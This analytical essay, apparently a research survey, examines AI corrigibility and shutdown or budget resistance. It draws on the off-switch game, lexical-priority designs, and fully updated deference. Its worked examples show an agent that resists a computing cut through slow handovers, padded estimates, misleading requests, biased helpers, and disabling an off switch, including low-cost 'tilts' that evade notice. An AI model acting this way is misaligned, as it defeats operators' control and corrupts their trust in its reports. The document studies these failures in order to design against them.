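In practice, developers would have to train the scores. Nayebi's Theorem 2 bounds the chance that, in a single decision, the assistant acts without approval, turns itself off, lies or has an impact. It allows for two errors, since the assistant's total score may be wrong by up to some amount and its plan may fall short of the best one. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 16 per cent with the first set of weights. With the second set it is over 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. Larger weights widen the safety margins but also magnify errors in the scores. The abstract describes the errors as averages (mean-squared error), but the theorem holds only if the total score is nearly right in every possible case, which is harder to ensure.

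Theorem 3 extends the bound to many rounds and to any copies the assistant makes of itself, with the same condition about errors. It also requires each safety margin to be larger than anything the assistant could gain or lose in later rounds. Nayebi finds that suitable weights exist only for impatient agents, with a discount factor below one third at best, and proposes capping rewards for more patient agents. The true limit looks lower, at most one ninth, because the possible later losses include all four safety weights, each at least as large as the weight on low impact. At a discount factor of 0.1, five rounds multiply the bound by 11,111. Useful agents usually need a much higher discount factor and many more rounds.

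Nayebi allows for gradual loss of control by measuring it on a scale from 0 (full human control) to 1. A corrigible assistant must not raise this value on average compared with doing nothing. But even if the assistant breaks no rules, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of the value ever passing 0.5 over ten rounds is at most 98.8 per cent.

### Violations with no minimum size

Both designs rely on gaps between options. Benavoli and colleagues use a shutdown variable with two values and a finite set of tasks. Nayebi's assistant has a finite set of actions, and the proof of Theorem 1 assumes that the assistant's impact takes only finitely many values, so there is a smallest value above zero. Nayebi describes the extension to continuous actions as "ongoing work". Neither proof covers an agent that can keep a processor for any length of time between a second and an hour.

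Exact compliance doesn't always need these gaps. A weight of α on each GPU-hour of resistance is a kinked penalty, so when returns diminish, a weight equal to v (say, 0.15) is enough. Nayebi's condition requires a much larger weight because it allows for the worst case, in which the smallest violation gains the agent the whole range of task value. The weight must therefore go to infinity as the smallest violation shrinks to zero. Such a large weight is excessive for slow handover, since 36 seconds of computing are worth only 0.0015 units. It is more reasonable for padded reports, where a single misleading word might win back all 200 GPU-hours.

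A kink can also disappear in training. Nayebi's switch and impact scores use absolute values, which have a corner at zero. A neural network trained to imitate them may round the corner off. Suppose the learned penalty for resisting by r is

√(r² + s²) − s

where s sets how far the rounding extends. For large r this is close to r, but its slope at zero is zero. With a weight of α greater than v, the agent's best level of resistance is

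r = sv / √(α² − v²)

With v = 0.15, s = 0.01 and α = 1, the agent keeps a processor for about five and a half seconds. Raising the weight to 10 cuts the time to about half a second, but no finite weight brings it to zero.

An agent with true lexical priority would choose r = 0 even with this rounded penalty, because it puts any reduction in the penalty before the task. But it is more exposed than a weighted agent to errors in where the penalty is lowest. If training mistakenly puts the lowest penalty at r = 0.002, the agent will overrun by exactly that much, about seven seconds, even when it has no use for the extra computing time. A weighted agent with the same faulty penalty would at least consider how the overrun affects its task.

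In the 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi offers two remedies for very small impacts. Designers can round every impact up to the next multiple of some step, or they can ignore impacts below a margin. Rounding up works like a fixed penalty. If the step is 0.01, even an impact of a billionth counts as 0.01, so the weight on low impact only needs to exceed 200 times the weight on the task. But the measurement has to distinguish a tiny impact from none. If every action has some unavoidable impact, the assistant incurs the penalty for the first step whatever it does, and can increase its impact to the end of that step without any further penalty. Ignoring impacts below a margin permits them, so an assistant that gains from having an impact will go right up to the margin.

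### When plans almost tie

The main objection to lexical priority is that it makes an agent less useful, because the agent gives up any amount of task value for even a tiny reduction in expected resistance. Suppose the firm's agent has two plans. Plan A has an expected resistance of 0.000001 GPU-hours and a task value of 100. Plan B has an expected resistance of 0.0000009 GPU-hours and a task value of zero. An agent with lexical priority picks B, although the difference in resistance is only about a third of a millisecond of one GPU's time. Under a fee on resistance, the agent would pick A unless the fee were above a billion units per GPU-hour.

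Cases like this would be common if compliance is continuous and uncertain. Suppose the command to release a processor takes time to arrive, with an exponentially distributed delay that averages 10 seconds. If the agent sends the command s seconds before the deadline, its expected overrun is

10e^(−s/10) seconds

The expected overrun is 10 seconds if the agent waits until the deadline and about 0.025 seconds if it acts a minute early. The overrun keeps falling the earlier the agent acts but never reaches zero, so the agent always does better on its first goal by releasing the processor earlier. It would therefore hand everything back at the start of the week and run no simulations. If it instead faced a fee of five times the value of the computing, it would send the command about 16 seconds early, with an expected overrun of 2 seconds.

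*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) raises the same problem for moral theories that give some reasons infinitely more weight than others. Such a reason hardly ever affects a decision if it applies only when a violation is certain, and it becomes absurdly demanding if it applies at any risk. A risk threshold between these extremes can permit each of two actions but forbid the pair. For example, if the agent may take any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing an overrun, two actions with a chance of 0.6 in a million each are allowed separately but not together.

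Benavoli and colleagues consider a version of the objection in which a robot that gives "do not kill" absolute priority might refuse to fetch coffee by car, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They reply that a shutdown instruction is clearer than most moral rules and its consequences are easier to model. The surrounding systems then have to make shutdown safe, as a qualified pilot does when an aircraft's autopilot switches off. In their model, human error affects judgments about the task but not about shutdown, so many plans tie exactly on obedience.

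The firm could create ties in the same way by scoring only whether the agent sends the release command before the deadline. Every plan that does so would get the same top score, and the agent could then choose the one with the best simulations. But this score would miss other forms of resistance, such as padded estimates. To cover padding, the operator would have to define exactly when an estimate is padded, which is hard because the agent is often uncertain about its own estimates.

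Another reply keeps the priority when a violation is certain but lets the task outweigh a very small risk of one. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, explains why this is difficult. If some benefit outweighs a small risk of violating a duty, it seems that a larger benefit should outweigh a larger risk.

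Limiting the value of the task avoids this, at least when violations come in whole units. Suppose the agent maximises the average of

−n + arctan(V)/π

where n is the number of overruns. The second term always lies between −½ and ½, so no task value makes up for one certain overrun. If plan A has a one-in-a-million chance of an overrun and plan B a chance of 0.9 in a million, A scores about 0.497 and B about zero, so the agent chooses A. But if overruns can have any size and r replaces n, an overrun of 0.1 GPU-hours lowers the score by only 0.1, and a better design can easily make up for that. The formula needs the same minimum size of violation as the proofs.

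#### A tolerance band

Learning algorithms often use a tolerance instead. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent considers every action within some tolerance of the best on the higher-priority objective, then chooses among these by the lower-priority one. A tolerance of 0.0000005 GPU-hours would be enough for the firm's agent to choose plan A.

As with any tolerated limit, an agent with a positive v will resist up to the edge of the tolerance. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related fault, in which agents gave up some performance on their primary objective without any gain on the secondary one. One attempted fix had the agent return to the primary objective after considering the secondary one. This required a second threshold, which the paper calls "basically a hack", and the two thresholds interacted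 in complicated ways.

A tolerance measured from the lowest available r also makes the agent's choices depend on plans it rejects. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and the agent can choose between a plan with r = 0.018 worth 100 and one with r = 0.010 worth 50. Both are within the tolerance, so it takes the first. If a worthless plan with r = 0.005 becomes available, the first plan falls outside the tolerance and the agent switches to the second. A fixed limit on r would prevent this switch, but if every available plan exceeded the limit, the agent would need another rule for choosing among them.

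## Treating the restriction as information about what is wanted

The designs so far assume that the agent wants extra computing as much after the cut as before it, and they add something to outweigh, cancel or outrank that preference. Another approach starts with an agent that tries to serve the operator's interests but isn't sure what they are. If the operator knows more about those interests than the agent does, an instruction to use less computing is evidence that more computing would do harm. The agent's v then falls, perhaps below zero, in which case it complies because it no longer wants the extra hours.

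### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this idea with a robot, a human and one possible action. The action has some value U to the human, which she knows and the robot doesn't. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for her. It moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing her, for a payoff of U;
- propose the action and wait, so that she can either let it go ahead (a payoff of U) or switch the robot off (a payoff of 0);
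- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.

A rational human lets the action go ahead only if U is at least zero. Waiting therefore gives the robot whichever is better, U or 0, while acting at once gives it U even when U is negative. So the robot never loses by waiting. If it thinks that U could be positive and could be negative, it strictly gains, and the gain over its next best option is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

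The first amount is the benefit the robot would miss by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice says yes, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90 per cent sure that she wants the hotel. Booking without asking is then worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5.

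Rob still asks in the second case, but he gains only half a unit by asking. The game assumes that asking takes no time or trouble. If answering took Alice one unit's worth, the confident Rob would book without asking.

The result also depends on why the human presses the switch. If the robot expects presses to be random, they carry no information about U, so the robot has no reason to wait.

### How human error weakens the result

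Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has accurate information about what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

To model less extreme cases, they suppose that the human lets the robot act with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

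If β is close to zero, she hardly ever errs. As β grows, her choice approaches a coin toss. For any given β, she errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ is the rate at which she becomes more likely to let the robot act as the action gets better, and a correction is a decision she makes against the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her corrections aren't random, and the second is what it would lose if they were. Waiting is worthwhile if the robot is uncertain enough to make up for her mistakes. A robot that is certain of U never gains by waiting, and it loses by waiting for anyone who might err.

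*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler model in which the human makes the wrong choice with a fixed probability, which may differ between good and bad actions. Suppose Alice errs at the same rate e for both. In the first hotel example, asking is then worth 18 − 26e, so Rob asks as long as she errs less than about 31 per cent of the time. In the second, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, and Rob stops asking once her error rate passes about 1.2 per cent. Neth points out that a noisy channel, which sometimes turns Alice's yes into a no, can also make asking worse than booking.

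In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli and colleagues object that this model unrealistically treats a human who errs as minimising her own utility. They instead model someone who reasons as well as her limited abilities allow, and prove that the robot stays under her supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what she wants. They conclude that systems trained to make single confident predictions of people's preferences risk disabling their own off switches.

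Designers can't solve this by making a robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies has a stronger incentive to wait but is less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

### A limit on computing as evidence

Suppose the engineering firm's agent wants only what is good for the firm. Computing beyond 800 GPU-hours usually improves the designs, but it might take processors that another team urgently needs. The agent thinks an extra GPU-hour is worth +1 to the firm with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Without further information, v is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

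The operator knows more about the other team, but errs 10 per cent of the time. She therefore imposes the limit in 90 per cent of the cases where extra computing would do harm, and in 10 per cent of those where it wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, once she imposes it the chance of harm is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

and the marginal value of capacity is

v = 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2

The agent now complies exactly, and would do so even if resistance had no cost. With a less reliable operator, the limit is weaker evidence:

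| Operator's error rate | Chance of harm, given the limit | v | Resistance (GPU-hours, k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | −2 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.31 | −0.85 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.21 | −0.24 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Some resistance becomes worthwhile again once the error rate passes about 36 per cent. At 40 per cent, the agent keeps a processor for between eight and nine minutes.

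With an error rate of 10 per cent, the value of an extra hour in the harmless case could rise from 1 to nearly 5 before the agent had any reason to resist, so compliance does not depend on a precise value. The agent also remains useful, because if the operator could have imposed a limit and didn't, the chance of harm falls to about 1.2 per cent and v rises to 0.93, so the agent makes full use of the processors.

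A limit has this effect only if it depends on whether extra computing does harm. If the finance department cuts every project by a fifth without reviewing them, the agent learns nothing about the other team's needs, so its v stays at 0.4 and it overruns by 24 minutes.

The example also treats the operator's decision as a yes or no, although a budget is a number. Suppose she tries to choose the amount of computing that is best for the firm, and her errors have a standard deviation of 20 hours. Before hearing from her, the agent's best estimate of this amount is 1,000 hours, with a standard deviation of 100. If she sets the limit at 800 and both uncertainties follow bell curves, the agent's estimate falls to about 808, because it gives her choice far more weight than its earlier estimate but does not ignore that estimate. It therefore expects the first few hours beyond 800 to help the firm,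 and under a smooth cost it takes some of them. The estimate would fall to 800 only if she never erred. An operator who wants exact compliance from such an agent should therefore use the limit to mark where harm begins, because the agent will adjust any limit it takes to be her best guess.

### Wanting to continue until someone objects

Thorstad applies similar reasoning to Thornley's First Theorem. He reads the theorem as describing an agent's unconditional preferences, the ones it has when nobody has asked it to stop. An agent, like Thorstad's dog, may prefer something different once someone asks it to stop. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier stage to Thornley's model, in which a human may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button.

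One effect of a request is that the agent should now think a disaster more likely if it carries on, particularly if people can say how worried they are. Because a disaster would be so bad, even a small increase in its probability may make the agent prefer shutdown. The same is true of the computing limit. Suppose the possible harm is −5,000 per GPU-hour, with a probability of one in 10,000. Before the limit, v is about 0.5. A limit from an operator with a 10 per cent error rate multiplies the agent's odds of harm by nine, however low they were, and v falls to about −3.5.

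An agent that reasons this way may still be indifferent to interference in itself, as the theorem assumes. It leaves the button alone because it expects staying on to lead to worse results.

The second difference is that an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will see continuing after a request to stop as worse than continuing when nobody has objected, even if the results are otherwise the same. The theorem's assumption of indifference then fails. In the marginal model, this concern adds to the cost of resisting, while the evidence in the request lowers v.

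Thornley argues that it would be hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of that standard and still not cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

This reply is more persuasive about catastrophes than about budgets. A notice that reduces an allowance by 200 GPU-hours is a weak warning, and an agent that generally respects people's wishes might still think that 36 seconds of computing is too little for anyone to mind.

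### Agents that have learned all they can

An agent that defers because the operator knows more may stop deferring once it knows as much. The Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out this objection. Suppose an agent thinks that one of three goals is right and that people know which. It begins to pursue the first goal, and people move to shut it down. It can infer that the first goal is wrong and that people will do better if it shuts down, so it should let them.

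But the agent may do better by avoiding shutdown, working out the right goal by watching people, and then pursuing that goal itself. Once it has learned everything it can, a request to shut down gives it no new information and no reason to comply. An agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U, but if other sources were available, a robot might disable its off switch, find out what it needs to know, and only then decide whether to act.

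In the computing example, suppose the agent has watched the other team's job queue and lowered its estimate of the chance of harm from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. A limit from the operator who errs 10 per cent of the time now raises that estimate to only 8.3 per cent. This makes v about 0.5, so the agent keeps a processor for half an hour. Exact compliance ends when the agent's own estimate, before the limit, is below about 2.2 per cent. An agent certain there is no danger will resist any operator who might be mistaken.

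If the agent has read the queue correctly, its overrun benefits the firm on average. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), some researchers consider it a feature that an agent treats shutdown as evidence about what is wanted, while others consider it a bug.

An agent may learn all it can and still be wrong. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this is likely for any starting beliefs that people currently know how to write down. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which presents the article as a reply to Russell's research group at Berkeley, imagines an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences by filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but isn't sure which colour that is. It would have a reason to ask people about the colour, but it would learn nothing from their objections to paperclips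 if it had never considered that paperclips might be the mistake.

The Arbital article considers making the agent believe that it can't learn any more from people's behaviour. But if their behaviour has no connection with the right goal, the agent has no reason to let them take over. An agent with doubts that no evidence could resolve would average over the possibilities and act as if it had a fixed goal. Designers want an agent that expects its own conclusions to be wrong even after it has taken that expectation into account, and the article offers no way to build one.

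A computing budget may be an easier case because the facts change. The other team might need the processors this week but not the next, so the operator continues to have information the agent lacks, unless the agent can see the queue.

### Errors in the agent's model

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey examined what happens when the agent's model is wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent learns a human's goal from her behaviour. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and only she knows which. A safe action is worth 1. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have made a sign error, which causes the agent to believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

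The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because it prefers that action in both cases. This loses 50 units in 5 per cent of games, or an average of 2.5 per game. Since the human can never earn more than 2, her average result is negative. Giving her a shutdown instruction that the agent can ignore doesn't help, because nothing she says could change what it does.

If the programmers instead force the agent to obey the instruction, she can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown. She earns 1 if the agent works properly and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty agent will bypass the point where she would give the order if it can find a way. Carey recommends looking for designs in which safety depends on one small, verified component, so that mistakes elsewhere don't matter.

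A sign error can make a computing limit counterproductive. If the agent mistakes the harm of −5 for a benefit of +5, the limit raises its v from 1.4 to 3, because the limit makes the case it wrongly thinks is good more likely. With k = 1, the limit therefore increases the agent's overrun from 1.4 GPU-hours to 3.

Smaller errors matter too. Carey and Everitt, in *Human Control* (2023), mention inaccurate starting beliefs as one reason CIRL agents may ignore instructions. An agent that thinks the operator errs 40 per cent of the time, when her true rate is 10 per cent, will overrun by 0.14 GPU-hours while the firm loses an average of 2 units per hour. Benavoli and colleagues describe one way an agent could come to overestimate her error rate. An operator who has to choose between options she can't rank may choose differently on different days, and a system that assumes she has a complete ranking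 will mistake this for error.

Neth adds that agents may not always want information. The theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average assumes, among other things, that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating often requires more computation than is feasible, and an agent that knows it may update badly can have good reason to refuse free information. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases can also have good reason to refuse it, because evidence can be misleading. For either reason, the firm's agent might start one more long job before it opens a message about its budget.

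### When the agent knows something the operator doesn't

An agent may not defer even when its model is correct and the human is rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the agent and the human share a goal but each can see something the other can't.

In their main example, a human wants help deleting files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit the older version or the newer one, and only the assistant knows which. They both receive these payoffs if the code runs, and nothing if it doesn't:

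| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to 1.75. Under this policy, which is the best for both of them, the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

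Giving the human more information may lead the assistant to ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if she sees only whether her version number begins with 1 or 2, the best policy is for the assistant to always ask. If she sees the full version number, the best policy has the assistant run one of two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.33. Her better knowledge makes it possible to avoid just the worst outcome, but only if the assistant sometimes acts without asking.

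Garber and colleagues consider why anyone should object to a policy that gives the human the highest payoff. One of their answers is that the modeled payoff may leave out some of what she cares about. At the engineering firm, for example, the agent's estimate of the firm's interests might include designs and deadlines but not the value of being able to rely on a budget.

The agent and the operator also have different information. The agent may know that a simulation needs only one more minute, while the operator knows how urgently another team needs the processors. Under Garber and colleagues' assumptions, if the agent can tell the operator everything relevant that it knows, no policy does better than always deferring. If it can share only part of what it knows, allowing a few extra messages can in some cases make it defer less. The firm could therefore let its agent make a full report before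 each cut takes effect and then treat the operator's decision as final. But the result assumes that the agent and the operator want the same thing, and an agent with its own use for the processors could exaggerate its need for them in the report.

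## Whether the first small step of resistance is free

An agent that expects extra computing to do harm will comply even if resistance costs nothing. For an agent that wants the extra hours, v is positive, and whether it complies depends on the marginal cost of resistance at zero resistance. Thornley argues that resistance almost always costs the agent something, but a standard result in economics suggests that the first small step can be nearly free. Each argument holds for some forms of resistance.

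### The opportunity cost of resisting

Thornley's argument is about opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the agent could have done with the time, energy or computing power that resistance takes. It assumes the agent doesn't value resistance for its own sake.

Under a computing cap, the same reasoning gives a cost that is positive from the first unit. Suppose that to win back one GPU-hour, the engineering firm's agent has to spend *a* GPU-hours of its existing allowance on composing a misleading argument against the cut. Each of those hours would have been worth v to its simulations, so

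κ = av

and the condition for exact compliance, v ≤ κ, becomes a ≥ 1. The agent complies only if resisting uses up at least as much computing as it recovers. An argument that takes 36 seconds of processor time and wins back an hour uses only 1 per cent as much. Making computing more or less valuable changes nothing, because the gain and the cost rise and fall together.

Any loss from resisting shutdown deters a neutral agent, even a loss that grows smoothly from zero. The slope of the loss at zero matters for agents that value what they gain by resisting. Under a computing cap, these include neutral agents.

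Thornley adds that people can make resistance less attractive to agents. Training agents to be averse to resisting would help, even if the aversion were weak and patchy, and people could pledge to stop supporting or trading with agents they notice resisting. Both measures depend on someone recognising resistance when it happens, and for the aversion that has to be the agent itself.

### Small changes to the best plan

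Some resistance needs no extra resources because the agent only slightly changes something it was going to do anyway. Suppose the agent must hand back six processors after saving and checking the results on them. Hurrying may lose data, and taking too long delays its next job. The best handover for the simulations takes 20 minutes, and finishing m minutes earlier or later lowers their value by 0.0002m². Each extra minute also recovers 0.1 GPU-hours, which are worth 0.001 units at v = 0.01.

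| Extra minutes | GPU-hours recovered | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.00125 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000002 |

The agent does best by taking 22.5 minutes.

The general argument goes as follows. Let T(s) be the value of the task under plan s, leaving out any capacity that the plan preserves. Here s is the handover time. If the best plan, s*, lies inside a smooth range of plans, T must have a slope of zero there. Changing the plan by d therefore loses about ½|T″(s*)|d², where T″ measures how sharply T curves. If each unit of change recovers g GPU-hours, then r = gd, and the cost of resistance is

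C(r) = ½kr², with k = |T″(s*)| / g²

This is the smooth cost that the marginal argument assumed, and it follows from the agent having already found the best plan for its task. In the handover example, k is 0.04, so the best level of resistance is v/k = 0.25 GPU-hours, as in the table.

Economists know this reasoning from the envelope theorem. When circumstances change slightly, someone who keeps to a plan that was optimal before loses only a second-order amount, roughly proportional to the square of the change. Akerlof and Yellen (1985), in *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?*, argued that people who stay slightly away from their optimum may lose very little while affecting the economy much more. For example, a firm that keeps its price fixed after a small shift in demand loses profit roughly in proportion to the square of the shift,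 but total output may change in proportion to the shift itself.

A late handover can have equally lopsided effects. If another team loses 0.05 units for every GPU-hour it waits, it loses 0.0125 units over the extra 2.5 minutes, ten times the agent's net gain of 0.00125.

Akerlof and Yellen's argument also gives a reason to expect compliance. If people stay away from their optimum because they lose so little by it, an agent might stay at exact compliance for the same reason. It would forgo only 0.00125 units, and working out a better schedule could easily take more effort than that gain is worth. But if training rewards good simulations in settings where slow handovers bring in extra computing, the agent can learn to hand over slowly without ever comparing schedules.

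The envelope argument fails when the best plan is at the end of its range. If the agent had no data to save, the best handover time would be zero minutes, and delaying the next job could leave the agent worse off from the first second. A sharp deadline at 20 minutes could have the same effect.

The argument also doesn't cover goals that exact compliance serves best. Thorstad points out that an agent may have several final goals, some of which, such as respect for human preferences, could conflict with self-preservation. Suppose the firm's agent counts every GPU-hour it holds without permission as a failure of respect. The agent serves this goal best at the endpoint, r = 0, so the loss from resisting can rise at a positive rate from r = 0, however little a slower handover harms the simulations.

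### Dedicated acts and tilts

A dedicated act of resistance, such as disabling a meter or composing a threat, is one that the agent would have no reason to perform except to protect its capacity. Even the smallest such act uses time and computing that the agent could have used for something else. A tilt is a slight change to a choice that the agent has to make anyway. The agent must choose a handover time, an order for its jobs and a figure for its unfinished work, and it can shift each choice slightly towards preserving its capacity.

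It can be hard to attach a cost to a tilt such as a padded estimate, because reporting 51 hours of unfinished work takes no more computing than reporting 50. Suppose the firm therefore penalizes the agent 0.05 units for each hour its estimate is too high or too low, while each hour of padding gains the agent 0.01 units. If the agent knows the work needs exactly 50 hours, the penalty is a kinked cost, and the agent reports 50.

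Usually it will be less certain. Suppose that the true figure follows a bell curve centred on 50 hours, with a standard deviation of 5. Raising the estimate slightly above 50 makes the error larger if the truth turns out to be lower and smaller if it turns out to be higher, and these are about equally likely. If F(b) is the chance that the truth is below the estimate b, the expected charge has a slope of

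0.05 × [2F(b) − 1]

which is zero at 50 hours. The agent raises its estimate until the slope reaches 0.01. This happens where F(b) = 0.6, at about 51.3 hours. The charge has a corner, but the agent's uncertainty rounds it off.

The firm could penalize overestimates more than underestimates. With penalties of 0.07 per hour for overestimates and 0.05 for underestimates, the agent reports 50 again, but only because the difference between the penalties is exactly twice the gain from padding. If the gain were 0.012 per hour, the agent would add about 0.2 hours. A more reliable solution is to have a separate program estimate the unfinished work, so that the agent's own figure doesn't affect its allowance.

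Tilts also weaken one of Thornley's reassurances. Thornley expects that when neutral agents resist shutdown, they will do it either by accident or overtly and with few resources. Resistance that uses few resources probably would be overt if it consisted of dedicated acts, because hiding them would take more resources. But a tilt can use few resources and still be hard to notice. Nobody who watched a single 22.5-minute handover would find it suspicious.

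### Resistance by accident

Thornley's paperclip agent, which builds its factory on top of the shutdown button, gives up no paperclips by resisting. It uses all its resources to make paperclips, and no plan that leaves the button clear would make more of them. Thornley calls this resistance accidental because the agent would leave the button alone if it were somewhere else.

A similar comparison can distinguish a tilt from an ordinary plan. In some weeks, the firm could deduct the time the agent spends on the handover from its next allowance, so that a slower handover doesn't increase its total computing. If the agent takes 20 minutes with or without the deduction, it is only saving its data. If it takes 20 minutes with the deduction and 22.5 without, the extra 2.5 minutes are resistance. For tilts, r = 0 is the plan the agent would choose if the choice had no effect on its capacity, which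 may not be the fastest possible handover.

This comparison can miss habits that the agent learned in training. An agent that learned to hand over slowly because doing so gained it computing capacity may continue after the firm introduces the deduction. Its handovers would then take 22.5 minutes in both conditions and would not look like resistance, even though the agent takes the last 2.5 minutes only because the delay once preserved capacity.

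Extra off switches make this kind of accident unlikely, but accidents with budgets may be harder to avoid because they can have a common cause. Suppose long simulations are the most efficient way to produce good designs, and the firm exempts unfinished work from cuts. An agent that favours long simulations will have a lot of unfinished work whenever the firm makes a cut, so it will recover hours every time without aiming to. A second limit would not help if it had the same exemption.

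A related problem is that the paperclip agent might build helpers to get more done, and those helpers might resist shutdown. Thornley replies that exact copies are easy to make and would share the original's neutrality. Making an equally capable helper that isn't neutral would probably require a training process, which would take deliberate effort and substantial resources, and which people could watch for. But an agent that only gives its helpers instructions could bias them toward resisting with much less effort, for instance by setting their stopping times a few seconds later.

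### When a little effort achieves a lot

Even a dedicated act with a definite opportunity cost can be worthwhile on a small scale if the first bit of effort achieves enough. A continuous version of the Allow and Resist example shows how. The agent can make one paperclip at the first step, or spend a share x of that paperclip on resisting. Spending x raises its chance of reaching a second step from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.8√x. If it gets there, it makes W more paperclips, where W was 2 in the original example. The expected total is

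(1 − x) + W(0.1 + 0.8√x)

and the agent maximises this total. Setting x to 0 or 1 gives back the two original options.

Each unit of x costs one paperclip, right from the start. The rate of gain is 0.4W/√x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero and therefore exceeds 1 when x is small enough. The rates are equal at

x = 0.16W²

With two paperclips at stake, the agent spends 0.64 of its first paperclip and expects 1.84 in total, compared with 1.2 if it allows shutdown and 1.8 if it spends the whole paperclip on resisting. Lowering the stake reduces the resistance a great deal without ending it:

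| Paperclips at stake (W) | Best share to spend (x) | Chance of a second step | Gain over allowing shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 74% | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.0064 | 16.4% | 0.0064 |
| 0.02 | 0.000064 | 10.64% | 0.000064 |

It helps to measure resistance by what it achieves. If r is the added chance of a second step, then r = 0.8√x, and the cost of adding r is

x = r²/0.64

which is a smooth cost. So a cost can rise at a positive rate per unit of effort and still have a slope of zero per unit of resistance. The opportunity-cost argument is about effort, whereas the condition for exact compliance compares what the agent gains and loses for the same amount of resistance.

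The square root is an assumption, and other returns to effort give different results. If the chance is 0.1 + 0.8x, each unit of effort raises it by the same amount, so the agent spends the whole paperclip if W is above 1.25 and nothing if W is below it. Returns can also start high but finite. If the chance is 0.1 + 0.8(1 − e^(−10x)), the first unit of effort gains 8W for each paperclip spent, so the agent complies fully for any W up to 0.125. It spends about 5 per cent of the paperclip at W = 0.2 and about 28 per cent at W = 2.

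Returns to resistance may instead start at zero, if the first few words of an argument persuade nobody. If the chance is 0.1 + 0.8x², the agent never resists by a small amount, but it still spends the whole paperclip once W exceeds 1.25.

How much the first effort achieves depends partly on the opposition. In some economic models of contests, such as lawsuits and lobbying, each side's chance of winning depends on the ratio of their efforts. The slightest effort then wins outright against an opponent who makes none, so neither peace nor one side's submission is stable. If the chance depends on the difference between their efforts instead, the first unit of effort has a limited effect, and both outcomes can be stable.

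An operator who approves requests almost without reading them is close to being an opponent who makes no effort. Suppose a misleading request's chance of success equals the agent's share of the total time the two spend on it. If the agent spends one minute on the request and the operator reviews it for ten, the chance is about 9 per cent. If she reviews it for only six seconds, the chance is about 91 per cent.

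### Measuring the cost of the first step

An operator could estimate the marginal cost at zero by varying v, the value of extra computing to the agent's task, and recording how much computing the agent recovers. If the agent recovers 0.08 GPU-hours when v is 0.08, 0.04 when v is 0.04, and proportionally less as v falls further, the cost looks smooth. If the amount recovered shrinks steadily and reaches zero while v is still positive, the cost probably has a kink. A sudden drop from a sizeable overrun to none suggests a fixed cost or a benefit that comes in lumps. Seeing the agent comply fully once is much less informative, because it may have had no use for the extra computing.

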